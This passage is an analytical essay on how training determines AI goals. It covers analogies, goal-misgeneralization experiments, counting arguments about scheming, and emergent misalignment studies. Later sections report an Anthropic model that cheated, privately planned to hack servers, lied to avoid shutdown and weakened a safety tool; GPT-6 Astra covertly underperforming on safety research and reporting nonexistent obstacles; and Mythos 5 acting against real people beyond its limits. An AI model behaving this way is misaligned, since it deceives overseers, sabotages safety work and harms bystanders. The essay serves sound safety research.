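If AI training is like the learning people do during their lives, a relevant example is a parent's love for a particular child, which grows out of years of feeding, comforting and playing. Adoptive parents come to love their children in the same way, without any genetic tie. Pope and Turner would expect an AI with suitable experiences to develop a lasting concern for the people involved. Byrnes uses nearly the same comparison but expects the opposite for an AI that lacks human social drives, because those drives make looking after a child rewarding.

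Breeding suggests yet another forecast, that an AI's care for people might be easy to instil and just as easy to remove once it got in the way of something profitable. Breeders have largely rid commercial laying hens of the urge to sit on their eggs, which is a form of care for offspring, because a hen stops laying while she sits.

Learning more about parents would do little to settle this disagreement. It depends on which part of human evolution and childhood corresponds to the developers and which part corresponds to their intentions, and we cannot learn that by observing parents.

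### Why none of the comparisons gives a precise prediction

Human evolution happened only once and we cannot rerun it, so it cannot by itself justify strong confidence about AI goals. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think that a second run from around the jellyfish stage would almost certainly give different results. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from few cases, gives a rough idea of how much one case should change a prediction. With no prior knowledge, it puts the chance of failure next time at (failures + 1) / (cases + 2). This is 1/2 before any cases, 2/3 after one failure, and 1/3 after one success. So the human case could shift an open-minded person's estimate somewhat, in a direction that depends on whether they count it as a failure. The formula also assumes that AI training is another case of the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

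Childhood provides many more cases than evolution does, but researchers can see only roughly what adults value and don't know the inborn rewards that helped to produce those values. To learn a rule that connects rewards with values, they would need to know both for the same learners. AI developers would need such a rule because they know the rewards they gave and want to predict the values.

Pope argues that once we know a person's inborn rewards, learning process and surroundings, knowing about evolution adds nothing to our understanding of that person's values. This is correct, but a child's surroundings consist largely of other people with inborn drives of their own. When a child learns kindness from a kind parent, the parent's drives affect what the child learns. A language model learns from text written by people with these drives but does not have the drives itself. No human has ever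 been in that position. The closest case would be someone who lacked certain drives but grew up among ordinary people, and that person would still have a body, a family and other drives.

It's also hard to judge fairly how the human case turned out. People tend to think that evolution and culture gave them mostly good values, but they are using those same values to judge. Male lions routinely kill cubs fathered by other males. If lions could reason about ethics, they might approve of this and conclude that evolution had served them well. An AI with goals that seem pointless to people would presumably approve of its own goals too. Human satisfaction with human values is therefore hardly any evidence that a similar process would produce values that humans like. However, people also disapprove of some of their inherited tendencies, such as cruelty and spite, so such a process can produce motives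 that the people who have them regret.

People who agree about how evolution differs from gradient descent still disagree about what the differences imply. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, while gradient descent adjusts every one of a large model's billions or trillions of parameters. Pope argues that this difference is good news because developers can shape an AI's thinking far more precisely than evolution could shape a brain.

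Yudkowsky and Soares take the genome's small size as bad news for AI. They suggest that human ancestors needed to seem like good friends long before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. A small genome could not hold complete instructions for lying, so it was simpler for evolution to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of separate conversational habits, so it has less need to produce real care. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody can tell from the size of the genome which effect is larger.

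### What the comparisons are good for

An analogy can still show that an outcome is possible. Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want other things. Children show that a learner with no fixed list of values can come to care about particular people, and dog breeding shows that deliberate selection can produce a reliable temperament.

Analogies can also suggest experiments. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, replaced reinforcement learning with a method modelled on evolution. In each round, they scored 30 copies of a language model with random changes to all the parameters, and then updated the model by this rule:

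new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score × random change)

The scores are standardised so that below-average copies have negative scores. Suppose a model has one parameter and two copies, with changes of +0.1 and −0.1, and the first copy does better. The standardised scores are 1 and −1, so the average of each change multiplied by its score is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. The parameter therefore moves towards the better copy without anyone calculating a gradient.

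On a puzzle that asks for a sum that reaches a given number, the evolutionary method raised one small model's accuracy from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method reached 32.5%. When short answers were rewarded, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to cheat unless the researchers added a penalty, but models trained with the evolutionary method did not. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the evolutionary method rewards a group of similar models, which is harder to exploit than rewarding a single model.

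This is some evidence that blind trial and error does not by itself cause unwanted proxies. It is weaker evidence about natural selection, because the model had already learned from human text, the researchers chose the score, and the changes applied directly to the network rather than through a genome.

Researchers can build the second level too. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system in which reward functions evolve, and each new one trains a fresh network. Successful pairs of reward and network survive into the next generation. Researchers could use a set-up like this to test how often networks come to pursue what the outer process selected for. They could run it hundreds of times, unlike human evolution, though the networks would be far simpler than brains.

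Inspired by childhood, *Bounded Alignment* (2025) instead recommends teaching an AI values in stages suited to its abilities at the time, just as owners house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes complex. Developers could test this by comparing a model taught this way with one that learned the same values only at the end of training.

Experiments could favour one comparison over the others. Researchers could give the same ambiguous rewards to two networks, only one of which already understands the intended goal. If both networks ended up pursuing the same proxy, a missing concept would seem a poor explanation for why humans don't value fitness, and the comparison with evolution would again be much more convincing. If only the network without the concept pursued the proxy, the result would strongly support Pope's argument.

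If AI training resembles childhood, small changes in reward should usually produce small changes in values. Pope expects someone who finds playing with dogs slightly more rewarding to like dogs a little more, not to want to fill the universe with them. If narrow training often changed an AI's whole character, childhood would be a poor guide, because people rarely change like that.

If training works like selective breeding, a trained trait will hold across the range of situations used in training and fail somewhere beyond it. Developers could test this by leaving the hardest situations out of training, measuring how far beyond the training range the trait holds, and repeating the measurement on more capable systems.

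## Which goal does training produce when several would fit?

When several goals fit an AI system's training record, something other than the record must determine which one the system ends up with, and writers in this debate disagree about what that is. Researchers can test their ideas by training an agent in a small environment where two goals coincide, then separating the goals and observing what the agent does.

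### Coins, keys and shields

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind, using agents that learned to play simple video games from screen pixels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The game kept generating new levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

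The coin had always lain beside a wall, so it wasn't obvious what the agent was running towards. The researchers made the end wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions next to the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to those estimates. So the same training produced one proxy in the agent's behaviour and another in its reward estimates.

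In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

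An agent that avoids obstacles will sometimes touch a coin by accident, which makes the size of the effect easy to misjudge. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than the 55.50% for a baseline agent included to measure accidental contact.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar failures in other kinds of system. It counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation, which rules out systems that simply break. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose the wrong order, the agent kept following it and incurring penalties, even though its observations included its falling score. The researchers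 also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still responded with the question "What's 6?"

One instructive case is a game in which an agent gains reward from apples and loses it to monsters, and shields protect it from the monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so it learned to prefer shields. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The training data contained the information needed to correct this, because apples had earned rewards and shields never had, but the agent did well enough in training for the error not to matter much. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters,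 behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

### How rare the telling cases can be

A proxy can therefore survive even when the training record distinguishes it from the intended goal, provided that the cases that do so are rare. Suppose that reaching the coin scores 1 and missing it scores 0, and that the coin lies away from the right-hand end in a share ε of the training levels. An agent that always runs right, and misses every one of those coins, has an average score of

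(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 0 = 1 − ε

If ε is 0.01, the average is 0.99, which is 1% below perfect. A real agent that looks for the coin may be slightly clumsier than one that just runs. Suppose the coin-seeker fails in 3% of levels, wherever the coin is.

| | Score, coin at the end | Score, coin elsewhere | Average score (ε = 0.01) | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
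| Clumsy coin-seeker | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Training for the average score favors the agent with the wrong goal. The last column gives the result for a different training target, minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what the best possible agent would score in a level and what this agent scores. Training for minimax regret looks for the agent whose largest regret in any level is smallest. The coin-seeker does much better by that standard, and it would still do better if only one level in a million had a moved coin.

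Maximising the lowest score would not distinguish between agents with different goals, because some levels are impossible and every agent scores 0 in them. Regret in an impossible level is 0, so the highest regret depends only on levels where a better agent would have succeeded.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that the difference holds in general. Because training never finds exactly the best agent, they assumed that it stops within some tolerance of the best. If ε is no larger than the tolerance, training for the average score can produce an agent that pursues the proxy wherever the proxy and the intended goal conflict. They proved only that this can happen, because they made no assumption about which of the acceptable agents training is more likely to produce. If training instead gets within the tolerance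 of the smallest worst-case regret, the agent will fall short of the best possible score by no more than the tolerance on any mix of levels, however different from the mix in training.

The guarantee covers only levels that the developers can generate, and it requires the reward to be correct in them. Neither condition is easy to meet outside a game. To apply the method to flattery, developers would need to generate questions where flattery and care lead to different answers, and they would need raters who can reliably tell those answers apart. The sycophantic ChatGPT update suggests that user ratings are not reliable enough for this.

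Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on agents that play a mouse in a maze. In one task the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, in another it usually lay on a dish, and the third was a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of levels in which the proxy conflicted with the intended goal, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents learned the proxy in the corner task and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels contained a conflict. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The share needed seems to depend heavily on the task. However, some writers have cited an earlier result from CoinRun as a sign that goals are easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in only 2% of that game's training levels greatly reduced the problem.

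The regret-based methods use a second program, the adversary, which stores levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score and trains the agent on those. The adversary usually chose conflicting levels far more often than they occurred. In the corner task, every regret-based method taught the intended goal when 1% of levels had a conflict. The strongest version also edited levels to make new ones, and used another program to solve each maze exactly and so find the best possible score. It taught the intended goal in all three tasks at every share of conflicting levels above zero that the researchers tried.

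Nobody can solve most real tasks exactly, so the researchers also tried estimating the best possible score from the best score any agent had achieved so far. With level editing, this version did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Agents rarely scored well in the conflicting levels, where chests are scarce, so the estimate was too low and the agent's failures looked small. This is a serious weakness, because people presumably need the method most where nobody has yet seen good behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that the adversary will improve as AI systems do, since a more capable system should be better at finding situations in which an agent goes wrong.

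### Counting the goals that fit

The experimenters chose the two goals in each of these games. For an advanced AI system, the list of goals that fit the training record may be enormous, and some writers argue that its length is itself a reason to expect a bad result. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines this counting argument for the case of scheming, by which Carlsmith means performing well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward an AI for getting gold coins during each training episode. The argument then runs:

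1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It must want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time would collect the coins too, so that it gets through training with its goal intact and can pursue it afterwards.
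3. So among the possible AIs that score well, far more are schemers than not.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

People use the same form of argument for the broader claim that far more bad goals than good ones fit the data, so training will probably produce a bad one. The scheming version is stronger in one way, because it explains why so many goals would fit, but it needs more assumptions. The AI must understand that it is in training, it must care about what happens after the episode ends, and playing along must protect its goal. Carlsmith is unsure about the last assumption, because training keeps changing the network even while the AI behaves well.

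Carlsmith also doubts the step from 3 to 4. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but this doesn't make cars hard to build, because builders don't arrange parts at random. Suppose there were 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of possibilities, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio matters a little when guessing where Bob ate, but his taste matters much more.

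Carlsmith therefore relies on a weaker argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith calls this argument "hazy" and admits it is unprincipled. It contributes to his overall estimate of a roughly 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human AI would be scheming, if it were trained by standard methods to pursue goals over long tasks and were aware of its own situation.

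### Why numbers alone settle little

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers. If the network trains on 992 problems, a function that gets all of them right can give any answers to the other 99,999,008, and nearly every such function gets about one in 20,000 of those right. If counting were a reliable guide, networks would therefore almost never learn addition from examples, but they do. Researchers once expected very large networks to memorise their examples and fail on anything new, for much the same reason, but larger networks have usually done better on new cases.

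Some networks fit the training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by adding a penalty for good answers on unseen data. The networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary gradient descent reached 98.5% on new examples. Many of the bad networks were close to the good one in the space of possible parameters, but ordinary training did not settle on them.

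Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to each possibility when they have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The 2026 essay *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with an old puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. Choosing two random points on the edge gives a chance of 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius and drawing the chord at right angles there gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random anywhere in the disc gives 1/4. The share of good goals similarly depends on how one lists the goals.

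A commenter on that essay replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any list unless somebody deliberately built in a preference for them. The essay's writer answered that a process can reliably produce a rare feature if it favours that feature. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce anything with legs, yet evolution reliably gives mice legs.

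The parody counts functions, but Evan Hubinger and other commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting networks instead. Imagine a network made of ten switches. A simple rule that fixes four of them leaves six free, so 2^6 = 64 networks follow it. A complicated rule that fixes nine leaves one free, so only 2 networks follow it. A network chosen at random from those that fit the data is then 32 times as likely to follow the simple rule as any particular complicated one. By this count, networks should learn addition, because the rule for addition is much simpler than a table of arbitrary answers.

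The correction answers the parody, but it also makes the number of bad goals matter much less. Each goal has to be weighted before the goals are counted, and most of the disagreement is about the weights. One commenter illustrated this with CoinRun. A vast number of strange goals would have fitted both the ordinary levels and the few with a moved coin, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin, presumably because the strange goals were more complicated. Simplicity doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Running right is also simple, and the agents learned to do it when nothing in training counted against it.

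Another commenter pointed out that CoinRun agents are far too limited to scheme. An AI that understood its training could score well with any long-term goal, so moving a few coins would not reveal its goal. This is the main reason not to read too much into the games. They are good evidence about which proxy a system learns when it doesn't know it is in training, but hardly any evidence about systems that do know.

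Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident. They are right that merely counting the goals that would fit training proves nothing. But the fact that gradient descent avoids memorising shows only that it favours some kinds of network over others. A schemer that wanted paperclips throughout training and afterwards would not be memorising anything, so ruling it out requires knowing which properties gradient descent favours and whether schemers have them.

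### What gradient descent seems to favour

The preference with the most evidence behind it is for simplicity. Carlsmith cites experiments in which networks with random starting parameters were more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, even before any training. A simple goal might also free some of the network's capacity, but Carlsmith estimates that the amount is tiny in a large language model. If 1% of a model's trillion parameters store 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. A schemer would need the concept anyway, because it has to know what honesty is to fake it.

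In CoinRun, the proxy "go right" may be much easier for an agent to learn than "find the coin". But for a language model that already has the concepts of truth and flattery, learning to act on one may be about as easy as learning to act on the other. If so, simplicity is a poor guide to which motive a language model will acquire, even though it explains the CoinRun result well.

A schemer may be at a disadvantage in speed, since it has to work out how good behaviour now will serve its goal later, and a system that just does the task can skip that step. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal, and that developers could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a schemer that only pursues reward in training might lose its original goal through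 disuse and come to pursue reward for its own sake. Few measurements support any of these estimates.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured some of the preferences directly in small agents. They trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers put 108 agents into mazes with pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object each agent went to first. Training had not taught the agents how to choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, calculated from three quarters of an agent's choices, correctly predicted the agent's choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

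Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, and crosses influenced them more than any other shape. After the second stage, agents still valued the features they had learned to value in the first. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. In its simplest form, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both until the total reaches a fixed target. Let the target be 4, and let colour and shape learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives:

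red = 2, cross = 2

Now train the agent on a red diamond. Red is already worth 2 and diamond 0, so the total is 2 short of the target, and each feature rises by 1:

red = 3, cross = 2, diamond = 1

If someone offers this agent a black cross and a black diamond, the model predicts that it will usually choose the cross (about 73% of the times it chooses either), although its latest training rewarded only diamonds. Because red already had value, the diamond gained little during that training. If the stages had come in the opposite order, the agent would usually choose the diamond.

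The full model allows agents to learn some features faster than others and to partly confuse one feature with another. It described 298 agents using 57 numbers. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with a single stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. This suggests that developers might one day forecast a system's goals from its training history. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single type of network.

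Their finding that agents prefer shape to colour does not hold across similar games. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the colour but not the shape, 89% of the time. Both teams used the same learning algorithm, so details of the pictures or the network must have made the difference. If such a basic preference can reverse between two mazes, there is little reason to expect a list of such preferences to carry over to a language model.

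In language models, the state of the network before the extra training appears to strongly affect how the model behaves afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule, looking for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. The models' internal activity before this training predicted how well they would behave on particular questions after it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a similar pattern. For a given pair of subjects, how strongly a model picked up a behaviour in one predicted how much of it appeared in the other, and this relationship was largely the same across model families and sizes. In general, then, changing the training settings did not let researchers teach the intended behaviour without it spreading to other subjects.

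These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks a goal more or less at random from a huge list. They fit better with the idea that pretraining has already created a strong preference for some goals. However, pretraining does not build up that preference steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes applying the same training on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining. The researchers conjecture that the internal patterns these effects depend on can suddenly break or recover.

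### An experiment that would help to decide

An experiment on large language models could copy the design of the coin games. Researchers would train many copies of one pretrained model on tasks where the true answer is also the pleasing one, except in a share ε of cases where the two differ and only the true answer is rewarded. They would vary ε from zero to 10%, the order of the training stages, and the random choices made during training, then test every copy on questions where the true and pleasing answers conflict. They would also need to repeat this with models of several sizes and with versions saved at different points in pretraining.

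The rival accounts predict different results. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about proxies, copies trained with ε at zero should mostly learn to please, and correcting larger models should take about as many conflicting cases as correcting smaller ones. If pretraining makes the intended goal as easy to strengthen as the proxy, many copies should choose the truth even with ε at zero, and a very small ε should be enough to correct the rest. On a strict reading of the counting argument, the copies should differ widely, and many should have goals nobody thought to test for. Results that depended mainly on which saved version the researchers started from would favour Marks and colleagues.

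Even a clear result would miss a schemer that recognised the test, because it would tell the truth in it. Researchers could reduce this problem with invented documents like those Højmark and colleagues used to change a model's beliefs. A system's motives may also change after training ends. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* suggests that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives, and that systems with lasting memory might pass goals to one another much as people do through culture. Researchers could look for such changes by letting the trained copies work and exchange notes for a long time, then repeating the tests.

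## What language models have shown so far

Developers and outside testers have seen large language models pick up tendencies that nobody directly trained into them. These experiments are less tidy than the coin games, but they involve the kind of system people worry about.

### Insecure code and poisoned fish

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on requests for Python code. In the training examples, the assistant always wrote code with security holes and never mentioned them. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

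Models trained on secure code behaved normally, as did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance to teach a class.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to narrow training that erodes a model's earlier safety training. But if erosion were the whole explanation, training on insecure code requested for a class should have had as large an effect. The theory of Marks and colleagues explains the difference better, because it implies that writing a flaw the user asked for is not evidence of malice.

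Later results complicate this comparison. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and added a note about preparing class materials to their test questions, much like the notes in the training examples. The model trained to write insecure code for teaching almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when the note was added. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

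They found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish recipes made up 20% of the set and each contained a poisonous ingredient, while all the other recipes were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry. None were misaligned when the user mentioned a road trip instead, or asked about quick money without naming an industry.

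Similarly, GPT-4o trained on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. But when asked to format its answers as a Python string, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

Of the four accounts, the theory of Marks and colleagues best explains why the bad behaviour spread. Pope's comparison with childhood explains this less well, since it suggests that a small change in training should produce a small change in values. Shard theory explains the dependence on context well, because it describes learned influences that become active only in situations like those that produced them. A model that starts behaving badly when fish are mentioned is hard to describe as one character with stable traits. Yudkowsky and Soares expected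 complications of some kind, but that expectation is so broad that most of these results would have fitted it.

### Cheating that led to lying and sabotage

Reward hacking happens in ordinary training, whereas no developer would deliberately train a product on poisoned recipes. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

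The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with fictional criminals and pretend that it shared its developers' aims. When a user asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down. It then wrote a plausible lie about wanting to help people, although nobody had trained it to deceive anyone. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

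The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned such cheats, but because of the hints, it doesn't show how often a model would discover them without help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent experiments that the habit of cheating generalises widely.

Byrnes would expect a system that learns by searching for whatever succeeds to become more ruthless, and this one did. But the details of its behavior look more like the villains that Marks and colleagues describe. Fiction has many machines that secretly plan to hack their makers and fear being switched off, whereas rewarding a system for passing programming tests gives it no obvious reason to do either.

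### Why training on conversations fixed only part of the problem

Anthropic then tried the standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave has a general part, m, and an extra part, c, that is active only in programming. It misbehaves with probability σ(m) in a conversation and σ(m + c) in a programming task. Say that learning to cheat has left m at −2 and c at 4:

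conversation: σ(−2) ≈ 12%

programming: σ(2) ≈ 88%

Training on conversations can change m, but c plays no part in those answers, so its entry in the gradient is zero. Suppose the training lowers m to −6:

conversation: σ(−6) ≈ 0.2%

programming: σ(−2) ≈ 12%

The model misbehaves a lot less on programming tasks than it did before, but still far more often than in conversations. More training on conversations would hardly help, because a training update can discourage only what the model does, and the model now misbehaves in only about one conversation in 400. A developer who tested the model only by talking to it would think the problem was solved.

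Dubiński and colleagues tried a milder version of this remedy. They took a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then behaved almost perfectly on plain questions. When instructed to use a Python string, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, roughly ten times as often as on plain questions. That rate is still low, so later training can remove most of a bad habit, at least when the habit came from a modest amount of data.

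### Giving permission to cheat

Anthropic's other remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. According to The Decoder, this greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while instructions that strictly forbade hacking led to much more of it. Anthropic says it now uses this technique when training Claude, in case some cheating goes unnoticed.

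This result is one of the more useful in the debate because a developer's natural instinct would be to forbid cheating. It fits both the theory of Marks and colleagues and Turner's claim that reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action. A model that cheats despite a ban has presumably thought about breaking the rules, and the reward strengthens that thought too.

Giving a model permission to behave badly during training may partly shift the bad behaviour to other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. When given no instruction, the model behaved much better than it would have if the training examples had lacked that line, but it became misaligned again under innocent instructions, such as one to be maximally truth-seeking. In terms of the example above, the training had raised c instead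 of m, and c was now active whenever the model received an instruction of a similar form.

In another experiment, the training set included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained on it without an inoculating instruction called themselves Hitler in 31% of their answers when a question used that format. The researchers trained other models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of these rarely or never called themselves Hitler when the instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. Some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

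These experiments used answers that the model had not written. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, so the researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions. When it was later given the exact instruction used in training, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers. Under instructions with a similar or opposite meaning, it gave no misaligned answers. Inoculation prompting probably works better in real training than in the worst of these tests, but it did not eliminate the problem.

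### Flattery and quiet underperformance

After an update in 2025, ChatGPT flattered its users, which OpenAI thought a reward based on users' approval had encouraged. Yudkowsky and Soares, Turner, and Byrnes all give reasons to expect such flattery, so the episode does little to show which of their accounts is right. It is more useful as evidence about whether developers can correct such faults, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. However, users could see the flattery, and developers may be slower to notice a fault that a model hides.

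In August 2026 some OpenAI researchers noticed such a fault in GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model. When they used it for safety research, it added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to test models for sabotage made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

In November, OpenAI published its investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company tested whether Astra underperformed on safety research by giving it pairs of programming tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. OpenAI scored the work against a hidden list of items. Astra completed about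 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

Open refusals explained only a little of the gap, which was 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded them and 4.7 after it also excluded runs in which the model's private reasoning included a decision to withhold help. When OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. Many safety tasks involve unpleasant work, such as training a model to evade its monitors, and Astra seems to have done such work badly instead of declining it. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

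The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. OpenAI found that one of the automated graders used in this training tended to score Astra higher for quietly doing less than it was asked than for openly refusing or helping fully. The company could not establish that this grader caused the gap. It also found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, although Astra could have had such a motive without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

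In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no evidence of models deliberately underperforming without being prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was later found to covertly underperform on safety research tasks, a form of the behavior that nobody seems to have predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Soares took the surprise as a sign that "you have no idea what's going on in there". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought the model was just uncomfortable with tasks like teaching other models to get around their safeguards. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would have told the user it was uncomfortable.

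Both replies seem right. The motive looks like trained caution applied too widely, a familiar human failing, and OpenAI's evidence favours that explanation over a plot. But the concealment matters whatever the motive, because a researcher who gets poor work may wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work. Marks and colleagues had warned that rewarding an evasive answer could make a model more evasive elsewhere, and this case is an example if the grader did contribute to it.

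### Tasks pursued past their limits

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents (models that act on their own over many steps) went beyond what they were allowed to do in order to finish a task. Some of these incidents affected people and systems outside the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed in simulation an incident from AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. During the test, the model had acted against real people who had no part in it. In the reconstructions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. It also frequently acted against them in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

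The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse. Repeatedly telling it that the target was a real person did not lower the rate of attacks. The institute calls this pattern motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company.

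Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say they expected this kind of failure. "Finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" lead to the same behaviour in most training, so a model can learn the first goal instead of the second, much as the agent learned to run right instead of finding the coin. Byrnes also predicted that training for results would weaken a model's restraint. Mythos 5 could state the right answer about harm without acting on it, which supports his view that a system can understand ethics without being motivated by it.

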